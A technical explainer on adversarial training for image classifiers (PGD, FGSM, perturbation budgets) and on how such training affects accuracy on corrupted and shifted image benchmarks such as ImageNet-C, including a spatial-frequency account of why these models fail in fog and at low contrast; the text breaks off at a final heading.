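# Adversarial training and out-of-distribution robustness: why large perturbation budgets fail and when small ones help

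## How adversarial training works and how robustness to shifted data is measured

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, on inputs that an optimisation procedure has altered to make the model fail. It began as a defence against attackers, who can make an ordinary classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by shifting thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and the limit on how far the attacker may shift the pixels is the perturbation budget. Training on such examples throughout, with each one newly generated against the model's current state, makes the model much harder to fool within that budget.

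Classifiers also fail without an attacker. Fog, a shaking camera, a noisy sensor or an unfamiliar background can take an image outside the distribution that the model learned from, and accuracy on such out-of-distribution (OOD) data often falls steeply. These changes are much larger than an attacker's and are not designed to cause errors. Training against small worst-case changes might still help with them, because a model that ignores faint pixel patterns relies less on cues that noise easily destroys. But fog looks nothing like an attacker's pattern, and adversarially trained models tend to be less accurate on clean images. Published experiments conflict, and comparing them requires checking what each one trained on and how it measured robustness.

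### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters that make the average error on the training data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. $\delta$ is a change to the image, with one number for every pixel value, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the budget permits. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause for the current model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution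 $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum means that training seeks the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

In most studies $\Delta$ contains every $\delta$ whose norm is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value in the image move at the same time by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so an L2 radius limits their combined size, and an attack can concentrate them on a few pixels or spread them thinly over all of them. For any norm, a low worst-case loss means that no change in $\Delta$ fools the model, but the model may still fail on changes far outside $\Delta$, such as those caused by fog.

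### One step of PGD, and FGSM

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbation in small steps. For an L-infinity budget one step is

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big[\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\big)\Big]$$

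The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Taking the sign discards the magnitudes, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ moves the perturbation to the nearest point inside $\Delta$, which for an L-infinity budget means clipping each value separately.

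Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, using a random starting point and seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, with both sizes in units of 1/255. For example, the random start might move a pixel value from 100 to 105. If the gradient there is positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, and the projection then sets it back to the limit of 108. By the third step the gradient may have changed sign, because the other values have moved too, and the pixel drops to 106. With an L2 budget, each step instead follows the gradient at a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than $\varepsilon$. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) also requires the altered image to stay within the valid pixel range.

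After the last step, the training procedure updates $\theta$ using $x+\delta$ as an ordinary training image with label $y$. With seven PGD steps, each update requires seven extra forward and backward passes through the network.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step case, and the older of the two. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set

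$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

which is PGD from a standing start with $\alpha=\varepsilon$. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient goes straight to the edge of the budget. This only doubles the cost of training, but at large radii it can fail badly: Mądry and colleagues found that networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. At small radii the loss is often close enough to a straight line that both methods find nearly the same examples. Kireev and colleagues accordingly used the one-step method for small radii and ten-step PGD for L-infinity radii of 8/255 and 10/255.

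Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such faint changes matter using a linear unit, which computes a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at $\varepsilon=1/255$ the sum moves by about $12m$. Random shifts of plus or minus 1/255 mostly cancel, moving the sum by only about $0.22m$ if the weights are roughly equal in size. The worst-case shift therefore moves the sum about 55 times as far as a random one of the same length.

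Their control experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, supports this. A network trained with random noise of the full radius on every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise and 17.9% for an adversarially trained one.

### Mixing in clean images

Goodfellow and colleagues did not train on adversarial examples alone. Their objective kept the clean loss and added the adversarial one. In the notation above, with a mixing weight $\lambda$, it becomes

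$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\lambda)\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ recovers the min-max objective, and $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner maximum and set $\lambda=0.5$, an initial guess that worked well enough that they didn't tune it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, add the two losses without weights, which is equivalent to $\lambda=0.5$ up to a constant factor. They wanted to improve accuracy rather than defend against an attacker.

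A "small budget" can mean a small radius or a limited role for adversarial examples beside clean ones, and researchers can choose either without the other. Kireev and colleagues mostly use a small radius with batches made up entirely of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used a very large radius, a quarter of the full pixel range, but gave clean and adversarial digits equal weight. Xie and colleagues limit both. If one of their models does well on foggy images, we can't tell from that result alone which restriction helped.

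### How large the budgets are

L-infinity and L2 radii are not directly comparable. For an image with $n$ values, an L-infinity radius $\varepsilon$ allows an L2 change of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, reached when every value changes by $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an L2 size close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so the multiplier in both cases is about 55.4.

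| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image, pixel values from 0 to 1 | L2 size |
| --- | --- |
| L2 radius that served Kireev and colleagues best on corrupted images | at most 0.1 |
| L-infinity radius 1/255 | at most 0.22 |
| L-infinity radius 8/255 | at most 1.74 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | about 2.8 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 5.5 |

Moderate noise is therefore about three times as long as the largest change an attacker can make with a budget of 8/255, and about 25 times as long as the largest under 1/255. Training against these smaller changes might still improve robustness to shifted data, and the linear unit suggests why. An attack of L2 radius $r$ can shift the weighted sum by $r$ times the length of the weight vector. Gaussian noise typically shifts it by $\sigma$ times that length, because nearly all of the noise points in directions that don't affect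 the sum. An attack of radius 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1 therefore disturb the unit about equally, although the noise is 55 times as long. Real networks are not linear and fog is not random noise, so the argument only makes a benefit plausible, and it is weaker for weather than for noise.

Researchers set a security budget by how far an attacker could alter an image before its true label might change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, uses 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, the large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Modest budgets, which researchers choose for accuracy on clean or shifted data, usually lie between 1/255 and 4/255.

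Whether a radius is large or small depends on the dataset and the purpose. On ImageNet, RobustBench evaluates defences at 4/255, while Xie and colleagues tried radii from 1/255 to 4/255 to raise accuracy. A radius of 4/255 on ImageNet also allows a larger L2 change than 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet images have more values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so 4/255 allows an L2 change of about 6.1, three and a half times what 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

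### The cost in clean accuracy

Making a network robust to attack usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. The adversarially trained version was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues trained a mid-sized network, EfficientNet-B3, only on PGD examples at 4/255, and clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Larger networks and extra data narrow the gap. By March 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 66.6% accuracy under attack and 92.2% on clean images, still below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues' network reached with ordinary training.

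Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. An ordinary classifier has to separate points, but a robust one has to separate the boxes around those points, which requires a more complicated boundary. Their smallest networks could not learn one, and under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. Other researchers blame a shortage of training data, or argue that robust classifiers learn different features.

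Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, it cut a large network's clean error on MNIST from 1.14% to about 0.78%. Xie and colleagues found that the order of training also matters. When they trained EfficientNet-B3 on adversarial examples and then fine-tuned it on clean images, its accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than with ordinary training. The same procedure made the larger EfficientNet-B7 0.3 points more accurate than ordinary training did.

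*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the most recent broad comparison, found the same general pattern. Across 229 models and seven datasets, adversarial training improved robustness to both worst-case and random changes but lowered clean accuracy. The random changes were drawn from a small radius around each image, so the result doesn't show whether adversarial training helps with blur or snow. The loss of clean accuracy also directly affects OOD accuracy. If adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on clean images by eight points, its added robustness has to make up for that loss before the model can do better on damaged images.

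### Corrupted images and the mean corruption error

The usual test of damaged images comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen synthetic corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images and called the result ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C is the same idea on CIFAR-10. The corruptions fall into four groups:

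- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Models are supposed to meet these corruptions for the first time at test, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four additional ones for tuning.

The score is an average because corruption robustness means expected accuracy over corruptions that don't depend on the model, whereas adversarial robustness means accuracy under the worst permitted change to each image. A method can improve corruption robustness even if it fails against adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, on sequences of slightly changing frames from a smaller version of ImageNet. The defence still cut the model's rate of prediction flips between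 frames by 41%.

To put easy and hard corruptions on one scale, they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean corruption error (mCE) of a model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{mCE}_f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

which researchers quote as a percentage, lower being better. Suppose a model's error rates on fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65%, which sum to 220, and AlexNet's sum to 400. The fog ratio is 55%. If the ratio is 70% on each of the other fourteen corruptions, the mCE is (55 + 14 × 70) / 15 = 69%. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's own measurements ResNet-50, a standard image network, has an mCE of 76.7%, with ratios that run from 57% on brightness to 89% on glass blur.

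Because the mCE averages over fifteen corruptions, it can improve even when a model gets worse on some of them. If training lowers the ratio by ten points on each of the three noises and raises it by ten on fog and on contrast, the mCE still improves by two thirds of a point. The mCE also depends on clean accuracy, so Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which compares how much each model's error increases from clean to corrupted images. ResNet-50 scores 105% on that measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its better mCE mostly reflects higher clean accuracy. But Kireev and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer for every image gets a perfect relative mCE of zero.

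Scores from different papers are not always comparable. CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet, so Kireev and colleagues report average accuracy over corruptions and severities, where higher is better. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) does the same on ImageNet-C but averages over nineteen corruptions, including the four extras. Baseline scores also vary. Xie and colleagues give ResNet-50 an mCE of 74.8%, almost two points better than the original figure, and some of the disputed gains in this literature are not much larger than that difference.

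### Test sets beyond synthetic corruption

Synthetic fog is a proxy for the data shifts that occur in deployment. Several other test sets resemble those shifts more closely or test for a particular weakness.

- **ImageNet-A** holds 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced it, and *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes the filter: the collectors discarded every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. A plain ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero by construction (3.1% in Xie and colleagues' table).
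- **ImageNet-R**, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 classes, such as paintings, sculptures and embroidery.
- **ImageNet-Sketch**, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, consists of sketch-like images that match the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale.
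- **Stylized-ImageNet** is ImageNet redone by style transfer, which destroys local texture and keeps overall shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used it to push networks towards recognising shape.
- **ObjectNet**, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, contains 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints set at random. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet, and on those the classifiers they tested did 40 to 45% worse.
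- **ImageNet-V2** has 10,000 new photographs, which its makers gathered by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift of the six. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found that models ranked in almost exactly the same order on its new photographs as on the original test set, and that each point of accuracy gained on the original set brought more than a point on the new one. A method can therefore raise OOD accuracy just by raising clean accuracy, so some studies report effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts.

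## Ready-made robust models tested on ImageNet-C

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared robustness to adversarial attacks with robustness to random corruption in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They left out adversarially trained ImageNet models because they knew of no public one that withstood strong PGD attacks. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) obtained two such models from other research groups and tested them unmodified on ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Both did about ten points worse than ordinary networks.

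### A ten-point loss

The first model, a ResNet-50 by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, averaged 29.1% accuracy over the fifteen corruptions, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The second, a ResNet-152 from Facebook's research group, averaged 35.0%, compared with 45.0% for an ordinary ResNet-152. The Facebook network also has a denoising layer that the ordinary one lacks, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

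Fog and changed contrast did most of the harm. In fog the ResNet-50's accuracy was 5.8%, against 45.8% for its ordinary counterpart, and the ResNet-152's was 4.6% against 49.1%. On the contrast corruption the robust models scored 7.8% and 9.3%, where the ordinary ones scored 39.1% and 42.8%. These two corruptions account for about half of each model's total loss. Over the other thirteen, the average loss is 6.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 5.4 for the ResNet-152. (The leading explanation concerns spatial frequencies, and the next section takes it up.)

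The robust ResNet-50 was more accurate than the ordinary one on some corruptions: 53.4% against 44.8% on pixelation, 30.8% against 26.8% on glass blur and 56.3% against 53.4% on JPEG compression. Its accuracy on clean images was much lower, at 60.5% against 75.2% in a separate test by Rusak and colleagues. JPEG compression therefore reduced the robust model's accuracy by about 4 points and the ordinary model's by about 22.

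The robust model trails the standard one by 14.7 points on clean images and by an average of 10.1 on corrupted ones, so its accuracy falls slightly less from clean to corrupted images, by 31 points rather than 36. I wouldn't read much into that, since a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. But it does mean that the ten-point deficit on corrupted images isn't all due to extra sensitivity to corruption. Much of it could be the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training, plus an especially sharp drop on fog and contrast.

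A third model, an AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues trained against universal perturbations, gave a different result. Universal perturbations are single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image, and they are a weaker attack than patterns designed for each image. This AlexNet scored 22.2% on ImageNet-C, against 21.1% for an ordinary one. The gain comes entirely from the three noise corruptions, each of which improved by more than eight points. Without them, its average is 23.1%, slightly below the ordinary network's 23.9%. It too did badly in fog (4.3% against 18.1%).

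### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Ford and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that adversarial training would help, at least with noise. In a linear classifier, as in the linear unit described earlier, only the part of Gaussian noise that points at the decision boundary matters, and that part has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the noise on each pixel. If the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong is at L2 distance $d$ from a correctly labelled image, the error rate in noise is therefore

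$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. A 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. If training pushes the boundary out to 0.31, the error rate drops to 0.1%. Defending against small attacks and tolerating large random noise are, for a linear classifier, the same task.

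Deep networks aren't linear, so the researchers tested whether the linear formula still held for them. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which a network makes errors 1% of the time, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, though the distance grew more than the formula predicts. Several broken defences, which had only made gradients useless to an attacker, did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise.

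They then tested the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had released, trained at 8/255, on CIFAR-10-C. It averaged 80.9%, against 76.3% for an ordinary wide residual network. Their list of fifteen corruptions differs slightly from the standard one: it has speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost. The table compares the change on selected corruptions with the ImageNet-C results.

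| Change in accuracy after adversarial training, in points | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-152, ImageNet-C | AlexNet (universal), ImageNet-C | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | −40.0 | −44.5 | −13.8 | −17.7 |
| Contrast | −31.3 | −33.5 | −9.9 | −15.2 |
| Defocus blur | −17.3 | −23.0 | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| Brightness | −16.9 | −12.4 | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| Shot noise | −7.9 | +0.1 | +8.5 | +23.5 |
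| Impulse noise | −11.4 | −4.8 | +8.5 | +15.5 |
| Glass blur | +4.0 | −1.1 | +4.2 | +29.1 |
| Elastic distortion | +0.2 | −3.9 | +1.4 | −3.0 |
| Pixelation | +8.6 | +3.6 | +14.1 | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | +2.9 | −2.5 | +7.7 | +8.2 |
| All fifteen | −10.1 | −10.0 | +1.1 | +4.6 |

The two studies' results are more similar than their averages suggest. Results on fog, contrast, defocus blur and brightness get worse in every column, and results on pixelation improve in every column. The biggest difference is on noise, where results improve by an average of 19 points on CIFAR-10-C but get worse or stay level for the two robust ResNets. Without the noise corruptions, the CIFAR-10 gain shrinks to one point.

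Clean accuracy explains part of the disagreement. Adversarial training lowered it by about eight points for the CIFAR-10 model and by nearly fifteen for the ImageNet ResNet-50.

The benchmarks' file formats may also matter. CIFAR-10-C is uncompressed, whereas the public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, which add faint compression artefacts to each corrupted image. Ford and colleagues found that this can hide a gain in robustness to noise. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. When they corrupted the test images in memory, its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 27 points above that of an ordinary Inception v3, but on the public files the advantage was under four points. Compression can't be the only reason for the small advantage, because Rusak and colleagues later trained the same architecture on noise with a different recipe and gained almost 20 points on the compressed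 files. Neither group varied dataset, architecture, radius and file format one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

### Two results that conflict less than they seem to

Rusak and colleagues list two other reports as disagreeing with theirs. In one, they say, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing increased robustness to corruptions on Tiny ImageNet-C, a benchmark of smaller images. This defence, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trains a network to give similar raw class scores to an image and its adversarial version.

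But the 41% improvement that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported was a drop in how often predictions flipped between frames, not a gain in accuracy. A model that makes the same mistake in every frame never flips. Stability and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to give similar outputs for clean and noisy versions of an image, the best version's flip rate was 57% of AlexNet's, down from 58% for the original, but every setting they tried made the mCE worse.

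Logit pairing is also a poor proxy for adversarial robustness. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network trained with it and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that it may give some real protection, but much less than originally reported. The robust ResNet-50, by contrast, fell only from 60.5% to 58.5% accuracy under an L-infinity attack of about a quarter of 1/255, while the same attack took an ordinary ResNet-50 from 75.2% to 18.1%.

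The other report is *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), by Kang, Sun and colleagues, who trained and attacked models on 100 ImageNet classes. According to Rusak and colleagues, adversarial training there improved robustness to elastic distortion and JPEG artefacts, whereas they saw a slight decline on both with full ImageNet. Their ResNet-152 showed that decline, but their ResNet-50 improved slightly on both, so the effect depends on the model even within their own data. The two studies also used different tests. Kang and colleagues measured resistance to 32 attacks, in which an adversary picks the distortion that causes an error, while ImageNet-C applies elastic distortion and JPEG compression without regard to the model. A model could easily improve on the first test without improving on the second. Kang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of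 perturbation sizes and types, which would be useful here too.

### Handwritten digits

Rusak and colleagues also tested three published robust models on MNIST-C, which applies fifteen corruptions to handwritten digits, and compared each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. All three lost accuracy:

- Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity model fell from 86.9% to 75.6%.
- A model by Wong and colleagues, with a mathematically certified defence, fell from 74.3% to 68.6%.
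- A model that Rony and colleagues had trained against L2 attacks fell from 89.8% to 87.0%.

The Mądry model lost accuracy mainly on certain corruptions. Its accuracy dropped from 96% to 55% on impulse noise, from 88% to 27% on changed brightness and from 88% to 40% on images with stripes. In fog, however, it reached 63%, compared with 50% for the ordinary network.

These results point in the same direction as the ImageNet ones, but I think they support them only weakly. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can erase small changes by thresholding, which means treating every value above some cutoff as white and every value below it as black. Ford and colleagues point out that the Mądry model seems to do this. Thresholding doesn't help when a corruption pushes pixels across the cutoff. In their test with pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, the robust model scored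 27.5% and the ordinary one 81.4%. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so a network can't use thresholding on ImageNet.

### Scores from 2025

Researchers still train at the same security budgets and report corruption accuracy. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a dozen existing methods and three variants of their own, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Standard adversarial training scored 75.2% on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18 and 74.8% with a larger wide residual network.

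These figures can't be fairly compared with the 80.9% that Ford and colleagues found in 2019, or with that study's 76.3% for an undefended network. The new figures are lower than both, but Wang and colleagues tested only the highest of the five severities, while the older numbers average over all five. Wang and colleagues also include no undefended network, so their table doesn't show whether adversarial training helped or hurt.

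The table is more useful for comparing robust models with each other. After standard adversarial training, the larger network was three points more accurate than the smaller one on clean images but no better on corrupted ones. Giving clean and adversarial images equal weight in the loss raised the larger network's corruption accuracy by 1.5 points but didn't change the smaller one's. The best of the new variants trains three copies of a network, one on clean images, one against L-infinity attacks and one against L2 attacks, and periodically averages their weights. It reached 77.8% with the smaller network and 79.6% with the larger one.

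So corruption accuracy can improve by several points while the L-infinity budget stays at 8/255. Clean images are one likely reason, but weight averaging often improves accuracy by itself, and the table doesn't separate their effects. Some of its entries are also hard to believe. One method that defends against attacks in several norms at once scored 82.9% on clean images with the ResNet-18 but 48.0% on CIFAR-10-P, whose perturbations are meant to be slight. A fault in the evaluation seems at least as likely as real fragility.

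### One radius per model

Rusak and colleagues don't give the radii used to train their ImageNet models, but the ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 60.5% makes a radius near 4/255, the usual ImageNet security budget, plausible. Wang and colleagues tested two existing adversarial training methods on the same architecture with that budget, and these scored 55.6% and 64.0% on clean images. However, the training recipe also affects clean accuracy.

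Whatever the exact radii, these groups built their models to withstand attacks and didn't tune them for fog or blur. The ImageNet-C results are good evidence that such ready-made models will usually perform worse on corrupted images than standard models. Rusak and colleagues conclude more broadly that standard adversarial training doesn't increase robustness to corruptions, but two ResNets, each trained with a single radius and a single recipe, are too little evidence for that general claim.

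Ford and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise of two strengths. With standard deviations up to 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 76.3% to 81.2%. With standard deviations up to 0.4, it fell to 74.7%. Testing only the stronger noise would have suggested that training on noise hurts accuracy. Adversarial training could behave the same way, and later experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 tested this by training the same network at a series of radii.

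## Why adversarially trained models fail on fog and low contrast

Fog and reduced contrast hurt all four photograph classifiers compared above, even the CIFAR-10 model that gained accuracy overall. Ford and colleagues report that model's accuracy at each of the five severities, alongside an ordinary network's.

| Severity | Contrast, ordinary | Contrast, adversarial | Fog, ordinary | Fog, adversarial |
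| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.73% | 86.65% | 94.90% | 86.75% |
| 2 | 94.22% | 84.59% | 94.75% | 84.65% |
| 3 | 93.67% | 82.09% | 93.98% | 79.16% |
| 4 | 92.51% | 76.40% | 91.69% | 68.41% |
| 5 | 85.66% | 55.29% | 76.58% | 44.17% |

At the mildest severity, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about eight points, no more than it does on clean images. The loss grows with each increase in severity. At the highest severity, adversarial training lowers accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on the contrast corruption and by 32 points on fog. Lower clean accuracy can account for only about a quarter of these losses.

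Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed the leading explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Their results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model also show how much two corruptions can affect its overall score. The model's average accuracy was again about four points higher than an ordinary network's. But its mCE, calculated with the ordinary network's errors instead of AlexNet's, was 108%, which is worse than the ordinary network's 100%. Dividing by the ordinary network's errors gives extra weight to the corruptions that network handles well. The ordinary network was wrong 10% of the time on fog and 5% on changed brightness, while the adversarially trained model was wrong 27% and 13% of the time. Over the other thirteen corruptions, its mCE would be 84%.

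The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Yin and colleagues' ordinary network averaged 82% on contrast, ten points lower than Ford and colleagues' network, so the average loss on contrast shrinks from 15 points to 5. The loss in fog is about 17 points in both studies, so it is the better supported of the two CIFAR-10 results.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes across an image. A sky that slowly brightens towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a sweater has a high one. The discrete Fourier transform expresses any image as an exact sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. In a 32 by 32 image, the lowest-frequency wave is constant and sets the average brightness, while the highest-frequency wave alternates from one pixel to the next.

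Most of a photograph's energy (the summed squared strength of its waves) is at low frequencies, but networks can classify images using only low or only high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies left, when the images looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% with only high frequencies left, when people could barely see anything in them.

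The researchers placed each corruption on this scale by subtracting the original image from the corrupted one and examining the frequencies of the difference. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency energy than a photograph does. Blur removes fine detail, so its difference image is also mostly high-frequency. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies. Lowering contrast pulls every pixel towards the average brightness by the same proportion, so the difference is a faint negative of the photograph, with the same mostly low-frequency spectrum.

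One hypothesis is that adversarial training makes a network ignore high-frequency patterns and rely more on low-frequency ones. This would make the network more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog.

### Testing one frequency at a time

Yin and colleagues tested the hypothesis first with a Fourier heat map, which shows how badly a network reacts to each frequency. They built it as follows:

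1. Pick one frequency and construct a pattern that contains only that wave, with an L2 size of 1.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed size, 4 on CIFAR-10, and add it to a test image with a random sign, separately in each colour channel.
3. Measure the network's error rate over 1,000 test images altered this way.
4. Colour the map's point for that frequency by the error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre, and repeat for every other frequency.

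A wave of size 4 is more than twice as large as any perturbation an attack at 8/255 can produce, but it isn't chosen to make the network fail. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but its region of low error at the centre of the map, which represents the lowest frequencies, was smaller. Yin and colleagues also mapped ImageNet networks, but none of those was adversarially trained.

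Their second test used bands of noise instead of single waves. They filtered Gaussian noise to keep only a square of frequencies around either the lowest or highest frequency, then rescaled the result to an L2 norm of 8 so that every band was equally strong. On the lowest band, which was three frequencies wide, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half the adversarially trained network's. The adversarially trained network did much better on high-frequency noise.

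They then checked whether frequency also predicts results on the benchmark's corruptions. For an image $X$ and its corrupted version $C(X)$, they computed the share of high-frequency energy in the difference,

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps 27 of the 32 frequencies in each direction and drops the slowest five. For pure Gaussian noise the share is about 71%, or $27^2/32^2$. They plotted each corruption's average share against the change in accuracy relative to the ordinary network. For adversarial training the fitted line slopes upwards, with losses on low-frequency corruptions and gains on high-frequency ones.

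Fifteen corruptions differ in many ways besides frequency, so a sloping line is weak evidence by itself. A further experiment makes it stronger. Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of a network and trained it without any adversarial examples. It made the same trade:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
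| Clean images | 96.3% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 77.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| All fifteen corruptions | 77.3% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

So on CIFAR-10, discarding fine detail is enough to lower accuracy on fog and contrast and raise it on blur and noise. The filter also did better than adversarial training on average and reduced clean accuracy less.

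### Training on noise with fog's frequencies

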